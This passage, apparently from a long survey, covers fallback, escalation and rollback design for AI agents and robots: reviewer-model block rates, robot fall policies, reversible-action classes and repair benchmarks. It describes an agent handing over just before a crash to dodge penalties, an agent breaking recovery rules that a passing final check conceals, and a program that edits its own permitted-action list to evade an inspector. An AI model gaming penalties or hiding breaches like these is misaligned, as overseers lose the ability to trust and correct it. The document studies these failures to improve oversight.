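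In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the model would block about 12 actions, 8 of them dangerous. A person reviewing only those 12 would have far more reason to pay attention than one reviewing all 1,000, but would not see the two dangerous actions the model missed. If no human is available, auto mode ends the process instead, which assumes that stopping is safe.

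### Who is responsible after a handover

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A handover can put someone in that position. In the preamble to UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, UNECE leaves responsibility with the driver because the system only assists. That is reasonable if the driver is watching the road and has time to act, but not if the first sign of trouble comes half a second before the car leaves its lane.

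Someone who takes over should be responsible for the choice they actually had. If a reviewer needs 33 seconds to understand a request and gets it 10 seconds before the deadline, they have no meaningful choice. If every option left does harm, they are responsible for choosing among those options, while whoever let the situation get that far is responsible for the lack of a better one. To make this distinction later, investigators need a record of when the request arrived, what it contained and which options were still open.

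An agent might also escalate to protect its own record. If its designers penalise only violations that happen while it is in control, it can avoid every penalty by handing over just before the crash. Plaut and colleagues (2025) divide regret into two parts, which helps with this problem. One part measures how much worse the agent's states are than those the mentor would have reached, and the other measures how much worse its actions are than the mentor's in the states it does reach. An agent that drives too fast and hands over 16 metres from the wall may do nothing wrong afterwards, but the first part of its regret is still large.

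Designers can apply the same idea by penalising the agent for the least harm that the person can still achieve after the handover. At 20 metres per second, handing over 16 metres from the wall would bring at least the same penalty as a crash at 12 metres per second. Handing over at 50 metres to a driver who needs one second to take over would bring no penalty.

That charge doesn't stop an agent from asking about everything. Plaut and colleagues count questions separately from regret because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A designer who combines them might charge a fee q for each question. An agent that keeps its fallback should then ask only if p > (w + q)/8. A small fee discourages pointless questions, but with a fee of 8 or more the agent would never ask, even if help were certain to arrive in time.

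## Combining fallback, stopping and escalation

An agent is moving an online shop's order database to a new format. It has taken the shop offline, which does 1 unit of harm a minute, and deleted the old table. A monitor then reports that the new format drops the refund history. There may be an archive of the refunds, but only an engineer who takes 20 minutes to respond would know. The agent has four options:

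- **Finish.** This takes 15 minutes and overwrites the snapshot that the agent would need in order to roll back. There is a 30 per cent chance that no archive exists, in which case the shop loses its refund history, a harm of 200.
- **Roll back.** Restoring the snapshot takes 10 minutes and loses every order placed since the shop took it, a harm of 90.
- **Halt.** The process ends and its record of the move is lost. The engineer responds after 20 minutes and then needs 120 minutes to repair the database by hand.
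- **Ask and hold.** The agent keeps its process alive, changes nothing and waits for the engineer. It then finishes if the archive exists and rolls back if it doesn't.

| Response | Expected minutes offline | Expected harm from lost records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 15 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 75 |
| Roll back | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Halt | 20 + 120 = 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Ask and hold | 20 + 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 = 33.5 | 0.3 × 90 = 27 | 60.5 |

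Asking is best on average, but an agent that ranked the options by their worst case would roll back, because its largest possible loss is smaller than that of asking (120) or finishing (215).

Halting and holding both leave the database untouched, but halting takes more than twice as long because the engineer has to reconstruct what the agent already knew. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as holding: the agent suspends its work and resumes only when a higher authority responds. Taken literally, an agent whose engineer never answers would wait forever. If the engineer takes w minutes to answer, asking takes w + 40.5 minutes in total and finishing takes 75, so asking is faster only if w is below 34.5.

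A time limit helps when the response time is uncertain. Suppose the engineer answers after 10 minutes half the time and after 60 minutes otherwise. The average is 35 minutes, so waiting with no time limit has an expected loss of 75.5, slightly more than finishing at once. If the agent instead waits 10 minutes and finishes if no answer has arrived, the loss is 50.5 half the time and 85 otherwise, an average of 67.75.

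### When each response wins

The harm under the default action matters most, because any of the four responses can be best depending on its size. If c is the harm per minute offline, finishing does 60 + 15c of harm, rolling back 90 + 10c, halting 140c, and asking 27 + 33.5c.

| Harm per minute offline | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.25 | Halt |
| About 0.25 to 1.8 | Ask and hold |
| About 1.8 to 6 | Finish |
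| Above 6 | Roll back |

Halting is better in the middle of the night, when hardly anyone is shopping and the engineer can spend two hours on a careful repair. On the busiest day of the year, the agent should use the quickest way to get back online, even though that method loses orders.

If the shop must be back online by a fixed time, the time left rules out some responses. Rolling back takes 10 minutes, finishing 15, asking up to 35 and halting 140. With 35 minutes or more left, the agent should still ask. With 15 to 35 minutes it should finish, and with 10 to 15 it can only roll back.

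Suppose the engineer is wrong about the archive with probability e, whether or not the archive exists. The expected loss from asking is then 60.5 + 94e, and finishing is better than asking when e is above about 15 per cent.

The quality of the agent's model matters because the 30 per cent chance that no archive exists is only an estimate. If that chance is p, the expected loss is 15 + 200p for finishing and 35 + 85p for asking, so asking is best for any p between about 17 and 76 per cent. If the agent's estimate is 10 percentage points too low, the expected loss is 20 higher than it calculated for finishing, 8.5 higher for asking and unchanged for rolling back. An agent with a poor model should therefore lean towards asking or rolling back, provided somebody has tested the snapshot.

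### Continue, abort or fall

A robot in the middle of a somersault has no time to ask anyone what to do, so its designers have to rank its responses in advance. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes viability-aware policy selection (VAPS), a system for humanoid robots. The robot has three control policies: one carries out the flip, one abandons it and tries to land on the robot's feet, and one falls in a way that protects the head and hands.

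Two neural networks estimate V_flip and V_abort, the chances that the robot would avoid a fall for the next second if it followed the flip policy or the abort policy from now on. A fall means that any part other than the feet touches the ground. Fifty times a second, the robot applies this rule:

- continue the flip if V_flip > 0.2;
- otherwise abort if V_abort > 0.87;
- otherwise fall protectively.

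The robot therefore gives up the flip only when the flip will probably fail, and tries to land only when landing will probably work. Within one flip, it can move down this list but never back up. A robot that has begun to abort can't resume the flip, but it can switch to a protective fall if the landing starts to go wrong.

VAPS uses "viable" in a narrower sense than viability theory does. It looks one second ahead instead of indefinitely, and evaluates one policy at a time, so another movement might still save a robot that VAPS classifies as not viable.

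Ju and colleagues simulated front flips by a Unitree G1 robot with random disturbances, and compared different sets of backups:

| Backups | Completed the flip | Head touched the ground | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Both, chosen once | 59.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| Both, checked throughout | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% |

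The backups lowered the completion rate for flips by 2.5 percentage points, so VAPS interrupted about 4 per cent of the flips that would have succeeded. Ju and colleagues had set the thresholds to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent, but they measured that rate on a separate set of stable flips.

Having both backups isn't clearly better than having only the abort policy. It reduces head contact by 3.4 points but increases falls by 18.7 points, because the robot often falls deliberately when it could have landed. Having both is better only if hitting the head adds more than about 5.5 times the harm of an ordinary fall. That may well be true, since the head carries fragile sensors and hits the ground much harder in a failed abort than in a protective fall.

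Ju and colleagues also tried to replace the three policies with a single network. Using the best network trained to imitate ideal choices between the policies, the agent completed 56.3 per cent of flips and hit its head in 10.1 per cent. They conclude that such networks learn how to fall but not when to give up the flip.

They then tested VAPS on side flips with a physical robot, the LimX Oli, and raised the first threshold to 0.3 so that VAPS would use its backups more often. The last policy VAPS chose succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. It succeeded in nine of the ten trials that ended with the abort policy, but in only four of the six that ended with a protective fall.

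### Which step should come first

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a longer list for robots in general. A learned model ranks the actions that the robot might take, and a fixed set of rules rejects the unsafe ones. If the rules reject all of them, the robot works down a four-step ladder:

1. **Safe stop.** Brake, using a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
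2. **Recover.** Reverse to the most recent state in which the rules allowed some action.
3. **Replan.** Generate more candidate actions, with more variety and a shorter horizon.
4. **Escalate.** Ask a human to take remote control.

The robot is supposed to try each step in order until one succeeds. The framework assumes that the robot can always stop safely, so if a safe stop counted as success, the robot would never get past the first step. The sequence makes more sense if a step succeeds only when it leaves the robot with an action that the rules allow. To keep the first step available, the rules also reject any action after which the robot could no longer brake in time.

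Braking first suits a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, because a robot at rest can still reverse, replan or call for help. In the database case, halting first would end the process that has to carry out the other steps. Even if the agent held instead of halting, following the ladder would mean rolling back before asking anyone, at a cost of 100 instead of 60.5. A step should come early if it does little harm and keeps the later steps possible. Asking a question does almost no harm, so the agent can often ask at the start and work through the other steps while it waits.

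*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a simpler rule for AI agents that have strayed from their task. The system rolls back if it finds that the agent changed nothing while off task, and calls a human if any change was irreversible or unrelated to the task. The rule does not depend on how long the human will take, whether 5 minutes or 5 hours.

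*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that an emergency stop on a humanoid robot has to run a controller that keeps the robot balanced. Long, Abbeel and colleagues warn in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) that forcing a fast-moving robot to stop upright can do more damage than a controlled fall. Their system, Safe-Stop, therefore tries to stop the robot only if the stop is likely to work, and otherwise lets it fall with its joints damped.

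Long and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, carrying on briefly, may sometimes be better. A robot that can't stop now might be able to stop a moment later, for instance once its foot lands at the end of a running step. Safe-Stop doesn't check for this, so it may make the robot fall when one more step would have let it stop.

### Why several fallbacks cover more than one

Each fallback works only from certain states, which *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls its recoverable set. This set is the capture basin of a safe region when the agent can use only that fallback and has a fixed time to reach the region. An agent with several fallbacks can recover from any state where at least one of them works, so its recoverable states are the union of the individual sets. Likewise, *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that a union of viable sets, in which an agent can stay safe for ever,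 is itself viable, because the agent can stay in whichever set it is already in.

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, turn this idea into a method. CBF stands for control barrier function, a function that limits how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set. At each moment, the robot simulates every fallback π in its library for the next T seconds and computes

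H_π(x) = the smallest safety margin on the path that π produces from x.

The state is covered if H_π(x) is at least zero for some fallback. Among the fallbacks with a positive margin, the robot selects the one that leaves it the widest range of permitted actions. It then makes the smallest change to its planned action that keeps it within that range. The robot usually doesn't carry out the fallback, which shows that an escape exists. If no fallback qualifies, the robot carries out the one with the largest H_π(x), to make the worst moment as mild as possible.

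The library doesn't need to contain every possible manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues prove that it contains a safe fallback if one of its paths stays within γ/L of the path of a policy that could keep a margin of γ, where L is the most the margin can change for each unit of distance between two states. For example, if the margin is the distance to an obstacle in metres, L is 1, so a fallback is safe if it stays less than half a metre from an escape route that has half a metre to spare.

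In one of their simulations, stopping is harmful. A robot meets stretchers that fill a hospital corridor and travel at 3 metres per second. If it stops, it blocks them, and if it retreats, they catch up, because its top speed is 2.85 metres per second. It has to turn into a side room and wait. The policy library succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, while methods with a single fallback succeeded in at most 14.

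That comparison is a little unfair, because the single fallback was always to retreat along the robot's own path. A larger library also helps only if the robot chooses well from it. Two other methods had the side rooms in their libraries, but one succeeded in none of the 100 cases and the other in only one. Both chose whichever fallback required the smallest immediate change of plan, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this kept the robot in the corridor until it was too late to turn off.

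In another simulation, cars met obstacles on black ice. They had no failures in 100 trials when they could brake, change lane to the left or right, or drive on, but failed in at least 14 per cent of trials when limited to any one of these fallbacks. For a drone in a crowded warehouse, increasing the number of escape directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8 in 100 to none and raised the average computation time from 13 to 23 milliseconds. The robots in these simulations looked between 0.75 and 7.2 seconds ahead, and the method generally can't guarantee that they stay safe after that.

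### Switching back and forth

A system near a threshold may keep switching between its normal course and its fallback, a problem engineers call chattering. VAPS avoids it by never moving back up the list. That is reasonable for a flip that lasts a second or two, but on an all-day delivery round, one false alarm would end the job.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, let a wheeled robot return to its normal controller. They measure how far the robot has strayed by a score V(x), and certify that the fallback can settle the robot from any state with a score of at most c. The fallback gives back control only when

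V(x) ≤ αc,

where α is slightly below 1. The robot has to get some way inside the certified region first, so a small disturbance doesn't immediately send it back to the fallback. In their simulations, α made no consistent difference, apparently because the region in which the fallback took over was already much larger than the one in which it gave back control.

Their robot had two fallback controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that usually recovers sooner. It may switch fallbacks only if the new one has a shorter maximum recovery time, which limits the number of switches. In simulation, the robot with both fallbacks could stray an average of 0.44 metres from its path before one had to take over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one.

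On the physical robot, combining the fallbacks also caused new failures. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path. When it predicted half a second ahead, it stayed within this limit in all 86 interventions that used either fallback alone. With both available, it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when it switched directly to the faster controller. Predicting three quarters of a second ahead prevented these failures. Jäger and colleagues had certified the fallbacks using a simplified model of the robot. Predicting only one step ahead worked perfectly in that model but let the real robot stray by up to 11 metres.

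### Setting the thresholds

Long and colleagues measured how often Safe-Stop gives up too early and how often it attempts a stop that fails. Two networks judge whether a stop will work, and the robot attempts it only if both have approved at each of the last five control steps. The researchers made both networks' thresholds stricter together:

| Required chance of a successful stop | Failing stops approved, out of 797 | Successful stops refused, out of 15,364 |
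|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72 | 873 |
| 0.90 | 51 | 1,118 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 1,491 |

Safe-Stop uses the strictest setting. Compared with the most lenient one, it prevents 41 failed stops but causes 618 unnecessary falls, about 15 for each failed stop prevented. It does less harm overall only if a controlled fall does less than about a sixteenth of the harm of a failed stop. That seems doubtful for Safe-Stop's fall policy, which only damps the joints, though a better policy could justify the setting.

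Requiring five approvals in a row has a clearer benefit. With the strictest thresholds, it reduced the number of failing stops approved from 114 to 31, compared with deciding on a single reading, but raised the share of successful stops refused from about 7 per cent to 10. The robot doesn't have to wait for the five readings, because it already has them when the stop command arrives.

A threshold on a predicted probability also needs that probability to be accurate. When Zhong and colleagues left out the part of training that corrects over- and underconfidence, their model distinguished risky actions from safe ones almost as well, but the average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 4 to 14 percentage points. A designer who sets such a model to reject any action with a predicted risk above 20 per cent can't know how much risk the robot will actually take.

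### Reporting how often the fallback runs

A robot that stops constantly never collides with anything, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that a safety system is good. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should also report how often a robot uses each step of its ladder. They tested their framework on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 attempts for each version:

| Version | Succeeded | Collided | Got stuck | Used the fallback |
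|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Safety rules only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Safety rules, actions chosen at random | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Safety rules and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Choosing actions at random behind the safety rules looks much better than having no rules if only collisions are counted, but it succeeds far less often. The results give only one overall fallback rate, so they don't distinguish a robot that brakes briefly and carries on from one that needs a human each time.

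For software agents, a high fallback rate may mean that the system interrupts agents that would have corrected themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents and found that the agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The agents resolved about 55 per cent of errors in tasks on a simulated desktop and 33 per cent in web tasks. Some of these errors were minor, such as typing into the wrong field. These figures support letting an agent continue after a reversible mistake, but not letting the database agent overwrite its snapshot in the hope that it will notice the problem.

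The fallback rate can also reveal a decline that doesn't show up in the accident rate. If a robot's fallback rate doubles from 8 to 16 per cent while its collisions stay the same, its normal controller is probably getting worse and the fallback is making up for it. If the fallback itself fails once in every hundred uses, these failures will rise from 8 to 16 in every 10,000 tasks, an increase too small to notice in a test of 600 tasks.

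## Undoing what an AI agent has already done

If an agent emails the wrong price list to a customer, it can delete the mistake from its own working text, but the customer still has the prices. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore divides the state of a language-model agent into two layers. The epistemic state is the agent's context, which consists of the instructions, reasoning and results that the model reads before choosing its next action. The agent can always return to an earlier context by deleting everything added since. The world state is everything outside the context, such as files, bookings and messages. Whether the agent can restore an earlier world state depends on what it has done there.

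Restoring only an agent's context can add to the damage, because the agent may resend an email it has no record of sending. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, lists duplicate actions among the failures that follow a restart from a saved state. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism. To avoid repeating actions, an agent needs a log of its outside actions that it keeps when it cuts back its context.

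### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo their effects on the world.

| Class | What undoing takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
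| Irreversible | No acceptable remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The classes come from database theory. A database transaction takes effect either completely or not at all, so a failed one leaves nothing to clean up. Running a long job as a single transaction is impractical because other users may have to wait until it ends. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of small transactions, called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, each small transaction has a compensating operation, which the program runs if the job fails later.

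In a traditional saga, a programmer writes the compensating operations in advance. SagaLLM, which applies the idea to language models, has the model find the right operation and fill in its details. *RAC* warns that the model may choose the wrong operation or fill in the wrong details, which would make the repair a new mistake.

### Reversible in principle and in practice

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files or changing databases. They added a class, "hard to recover", for actions that only a person or an outside process can reverse. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 31 as reversible, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels with suggestions from an AI model. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 of the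 other 73 were more pessimistic. These labels are therefore weak evidence that an agent can undo an action.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a wrong price on a website is reversible only until a customer sees it.

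Undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that other people have done since. In one test, an agent edited a file and somebody else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other person's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the other person's, but when both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In another test, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the other person's row.

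Zhai and colleagues define an action as reversible if doing it and then its inverse changes nothing. That definition covers an immediate undo. By the time a late correction arrives, other people may have built on the mistake, so an action that was reversible at first may no longer be.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

When a user changes a request halfway through a task, the agent has to decide how much of its work to keep. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback. The agent looks for the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the changed request. If that action is step i, the agent goes back to step

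k* = i − 1.

The agent undoes or compensates for everything after step k*, cuts its context back to that point and replans the rest. If it finds no conflict, it undoes nothing.

Take an agent that is booking a trip in ten steps:

| Step | Action | Class | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for flights | No effect | – |
| 2 | Search for hotels | No effect | – |
| 3 | Draft an itinerary | Reversible | €0 |
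| 4 | Book a flight | Compensable | €60 |
| 5 | Book a hotel | Compensable | €20 |
| 6 | Email the hotel's address to a friend | Compensable | A second email |
| 7 | Save the confirmations in a folder | Reversible | €0 |
| 8 | Book a museum tour | Compensable | €15 |
| 9 | Add the tour to a private calendar | Reversible | €0 |
| 10 | Buy a non-refundable concert ticket | Irreversible | Impossible |

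After step 9, the traveller writes that the hotel must have step-free access, and the one in step 5 doesn't. The flight is still fine, so under the rule the agent keeps steps 1 to 4 and undoes steps 5 to 9. This costs €35 and requires a second email. Starting over would also mean cancelling the flight, which would bring the cost to €95.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal under three assumptions:

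1. The first k steps fit the changed request exactly when every compensable and irreversible action among them does.
2. The cost of compensation never falls as the agent goes further back.
3. The amount of wasted work never falls as the agent goes further back.

The first assumption rules out keeping step i, so the agent has to return to one of the steps from 0 to i − 1. Under the other two assumptions, going further back never saves anything, so step i − 1 is at least as good as any earlier step. The paper calls step i − 1 the only best choice, but the assumptions allow an earlier step to be equally good.

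The proof compares only plans that keep the first k steps and undo all the rest. In the example, the agent could spend €20 instead of €35 by replacing the hotel, writing to the friend and leaving the museum tour alone. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes such a selective method for agents that have relied on a false memory. The method traces which later steps used the memory and repeats only those, although it can't take back irreversible effects outside the agent.

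### When actions depend on one another

The assumptions can fail when one action affects another. Suppose the agent bought the flight and hotel as a package, and the seller charges €100 to cancel the hotel alone but €60 to cancel both. Including the €15 fee for cancelling the tour, going back to step 4 then costs €115, while going further back to step 3 costs only €75. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that such discounts would break the second assumption and report that their tests contain none.

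The first assumption is easier to break. Suppose that before step 4 the agent had limited the booking system to hotels under €100 a night, and no step-free hotel is that cheap. The agent can easily reverse this setting, so the rule doesn't require a conflict check, and every new booking fails until the agent notices the limit. Zhai and colleagues reply that the language model doing the checking can take such dependencies into account, but in their algorithm it checks only compensable and irreversible actions.

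The order in which an agent undoes its actions also matters. If it raises a price from €10 to €12 and then to €15, it has to undo the second change first. Undoing the first change first would set the price to €10 and then back to €12. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM runs its compensating actions in reverse order, but the algorithm in *Revisable by Design* runs from the oldest action to the newest.

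*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where one part of a task depends on another. In its example, an agent looks for times when three people are free, then sends invitations for one of those times. If the calendar data turn out to be stale, the agent can repeat the search, but the invitations still give the old time. DART, the paper's recovery program, therefore does not roll back one part of a task if a completed later part has used its output, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that the agent isn't allowed to reverse.

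In 47 test cases, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, seven because of effects and five because of dependencies. Yang and colleagues found that none of the 35 rollbacks was unsafe and none of the 12 refusals was needless. People had specified for DART beforehand what each part of the task uses and which effects the agent may reverse. Every failure also produced a visible signal, such as an error message, but people often correct mistakes that produced no signal.

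When DART refuses, it restarts the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call always safe but wasteful. That is too optimistic for the invitations, because a restart doesn't withdraw them and may send a second set. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes one protection, giving each request a permanent identity so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. This works only if the receiving system keeps the necessary records. Without them, the agent may not even know whether there is anything to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't prove that an action had no effect. For example, a payment can go through just before the connection fails.

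### StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested earliest-conflict rollback on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each task took 13 to 15 steps. The user changed the request partway through, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. A second copy of the language model scored the outcome from 1 to 5. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally among seven ways of responding to the change. These are the five main ones:

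| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps wasted | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the changed request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116.6 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Add the change to the instructions, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110.0 |

The rollback did about as well as a restart and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps, but it used 17 per cent more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

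The timing of the change explains much of the saving. The change always came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, and contradicted that action. The rollback therefore usually had to discard one step, while a restart discarded everything. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, the change sometimes came after the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions. The rollback then wasted 2.10 steps and the restart 7.67, so the restart wasted less than 4 times as many steps as the rollback, down from about 15 times.

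The advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rolling back scored 2.07, restarting 2.48 and ignoring the change 2.08. Zhai and colleagues explain that the method needs an agent that can make a coherent new plan, so newer models may do better.

Even with DeepSeek-V3, it is unclear how much the undoing itself helped. The rollback scored 0.29 points higher than adding the change to the instructions without undoing anything. But when Zhai and colleagues divided the runs into four groups by the share of tools with reversible or no effects, the rollback scored higher in only one group, tied in two and scored lower in the fourth. The group scores also don't fit the overall result. Undoing nothing scored 2.78 overall, but its group scores ranged from 2.78 to 3.70, so their average must be higher than 2.78.

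### Irreversible actions in the experiments

*Revisable by Design* concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". For irreversible actions, this follows from the definition, because an agent can't fully satisfy a new request if it has already taken a conflicting action that nothing can make up for. The main StreamBench experiment doesn't test what an agent should do in that case. The first compensable action came at step 9 and the irreversible ones, such as payments, came later, so the new request arrived before the agent had paid for anything.

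The scripted runs did include changes that came after the irreversible actions. In those cases, every method had a quality score between 2.89 and 3.11, so the choice of method hardly mattered. But the scripted runs mainly measured how far each method rolled back, and no real model had to deal with the consequences.

When the algorithm reaches an irreversible action, it calls a procedure, "XFallback", which the paper never defines. An agent following the algorithm therefore has no instructions for the case where it most needs them. The algorithm also calls XFallback for every irreversible action after the earliest conflict, including those that still suit the user. If the traveller asks for a step-free hotel after step 10, the agent will treat the concert ticket as a problem even though the traveller still wants to go to the concert.

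An agent can avoid some of these cases by postponing irreversible steps until a correction has had time to arrive. In the others, it has to choose the least harmful outcome it can still reach, but the four classes don't rank outcomes.

### What people want from a repair

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused, and drew eight criteria from their explanations. Another 230 people then scored pairs of plans from 1 to 5 on each criterion and chose the better plan, producing 1,130 judgements. The last column below gives the change in the odds that people chose a plan for each extra point on a criterion, with the other scores held constant.

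| Criterion | What it measures | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent can carry out the plan | +29% |
| Focus | Whether the plan keeps to the core problem | +28% |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it deals with all the harm | −27% |
| Side harms | Whether it avoids causing new harm | No clear effect |
| Communication | Whether it informs the people affected | No clear effect |
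| Autonomy | Whether it respects users' choices | No clear effect |
| Likelihood of success | Whether it will probably work | No clear effect |
| Long-term resolution | Whether it prevents a repeat | No clear effect |

People preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. The exact figures deserve some caution, since it would be strange if people didn't care whether a plan worked. Plans that score well on one criterion often score well on others, so it's hard to estimate each criterion's effect separately. Priorities also varied with the situation. Speed mattered more when an agent was routing traffic, while communication and autonomy mattered more when it was supporting people's mental health.

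Two people judged each of 130 pairs independently, and they often disagreed. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If people choose each plan about half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and a kappa of 0.15 means two people agreed on only 57.5 per cent of pairs. Even a program that always picked the more popular plan would then match an individual's choice at most about 69 per cent of the time.

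Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in values. Some of it may also be noise, for instance because the two plans were almost equally good or people answered in a hurry. To separate the two, the researchers would have to ask the same people again and see whether their answers changed.

If people really do prefer different repairs, no repair is best for everyone, and a program trained on average preferences will often choose one that the person affected wouldn't want. An agent can reduce this problem by starting with an easily reversible step that almost everyone would accept, such as removing public access to a leaked file. It can then ask the owner what else to do, including whom to notify.

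Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to repair harm on a real desktop system. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of confidential employee data in a public chat channel. Each situation appears with both a 15-step and a 50-step limit, so the 50 tasks cover about 25 situations.

The researchers compared three versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked unaided. The other two each wrote ten plans and carried out the one that a second model picked as best. That model followed the eight criteria in one version and had learned from the 1,130 judgements in the other. People watched pairs of videos of the repairs and chose the better repair in each pair. The version with the criteria scored 75 Elo points above the unaided agent, which means people would prefer its repairs about 61 per cent of the time. The version that had learned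 from people's judgements scored 120 points above the unaided agent, which corresponds to a preference of about 67 per cent.

The gap between the two helped versions is less certain. People slightly preferred the one that had learned from their judgements, but when a language model judged the same repairs, it preferred the one with the criteria. The ratings also only compare repairs, so a high-scoring agent may still leave serious harm in place. In every task, the researchers told the agent that it had done harm, so BackBench doesn't test whether an agent would notice the harm itself.

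### When a good result hides a wrong decision

A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent chose the right way to recover. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, September 2026) illustrates this with an agent editing a document. Version A has passed a required check. The agent then saves version B, which fails the check, and something interrupts its work. Under the rules, it has to resume from A. If it resumes from B and happens to repair the fault, the final document passes, and someone who looks only at the document won't notice that the agent broke the rules.

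Zhang and Liu reproduced this case in 20 pairs of runs with real files. A language model wrote a faulty version B of a short document, for instance by leaving out a required phrase. One recovery program restored the latest saved version, and the other restored the latest approved one. The model then repaired the restored version.

| Program | Started from the approved version | Final document passed |
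|---|---|---|
| Restores the latest version | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Restores the latest approved version | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Four scripted cases gave the same result. The researchers designed the cases to produce this difference, so the numbers don't measure how often it happens in practice. The cases do show that a test of the final result can miss the mistake completely.

The starting point matters even if the final document passes its check, because each final check looked for only one piece of text, such as a heading or a number. If version B had contained some other error, the document could have passed with that error still in it. If a bad recovery rule works in easy cases, an agent may also keep using it where a repair is impossible.

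Saving progress was still worthwhile. After a failure at the eighth step, restoring a checkpoint took one extra action, compared with eight for restarting from the beginning. Both recovery programs needed only one extra action when the latest version was also the approved one.

Sometimes the right decision is to stop. Zhang and Liu tested a program on 18 cases in groups of three. In each group, the agent was allowed to continue in one case, the approval had expired in another, and an outside action with an unknown result made it unsafe to continue in the third. Each case ran twice, and the program decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. But Zhang and Liu supplied all the rules and facts, so the program never had to work out for itself whether an approval was still valid.

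Another test examined whether a program could hide a breach of the rules. A replacement program changed the list of permitted actions and then carried out one of the actions it had added. The run passed when the inspector took the list from that same program, but failed when the inspector used a copy saved beforehand. Even then, the inspector found the breach only after the action had taken effect, and nothing reversed the action.

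### When recovery is worth triggering

Recovery can also make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have completed. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured this by running tasks twice from the same point, once with a recovery step and once without. A rescue is when recovery turns a failure into a success, and a harm is when it turns a success into a failure. The average effect of recovery is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

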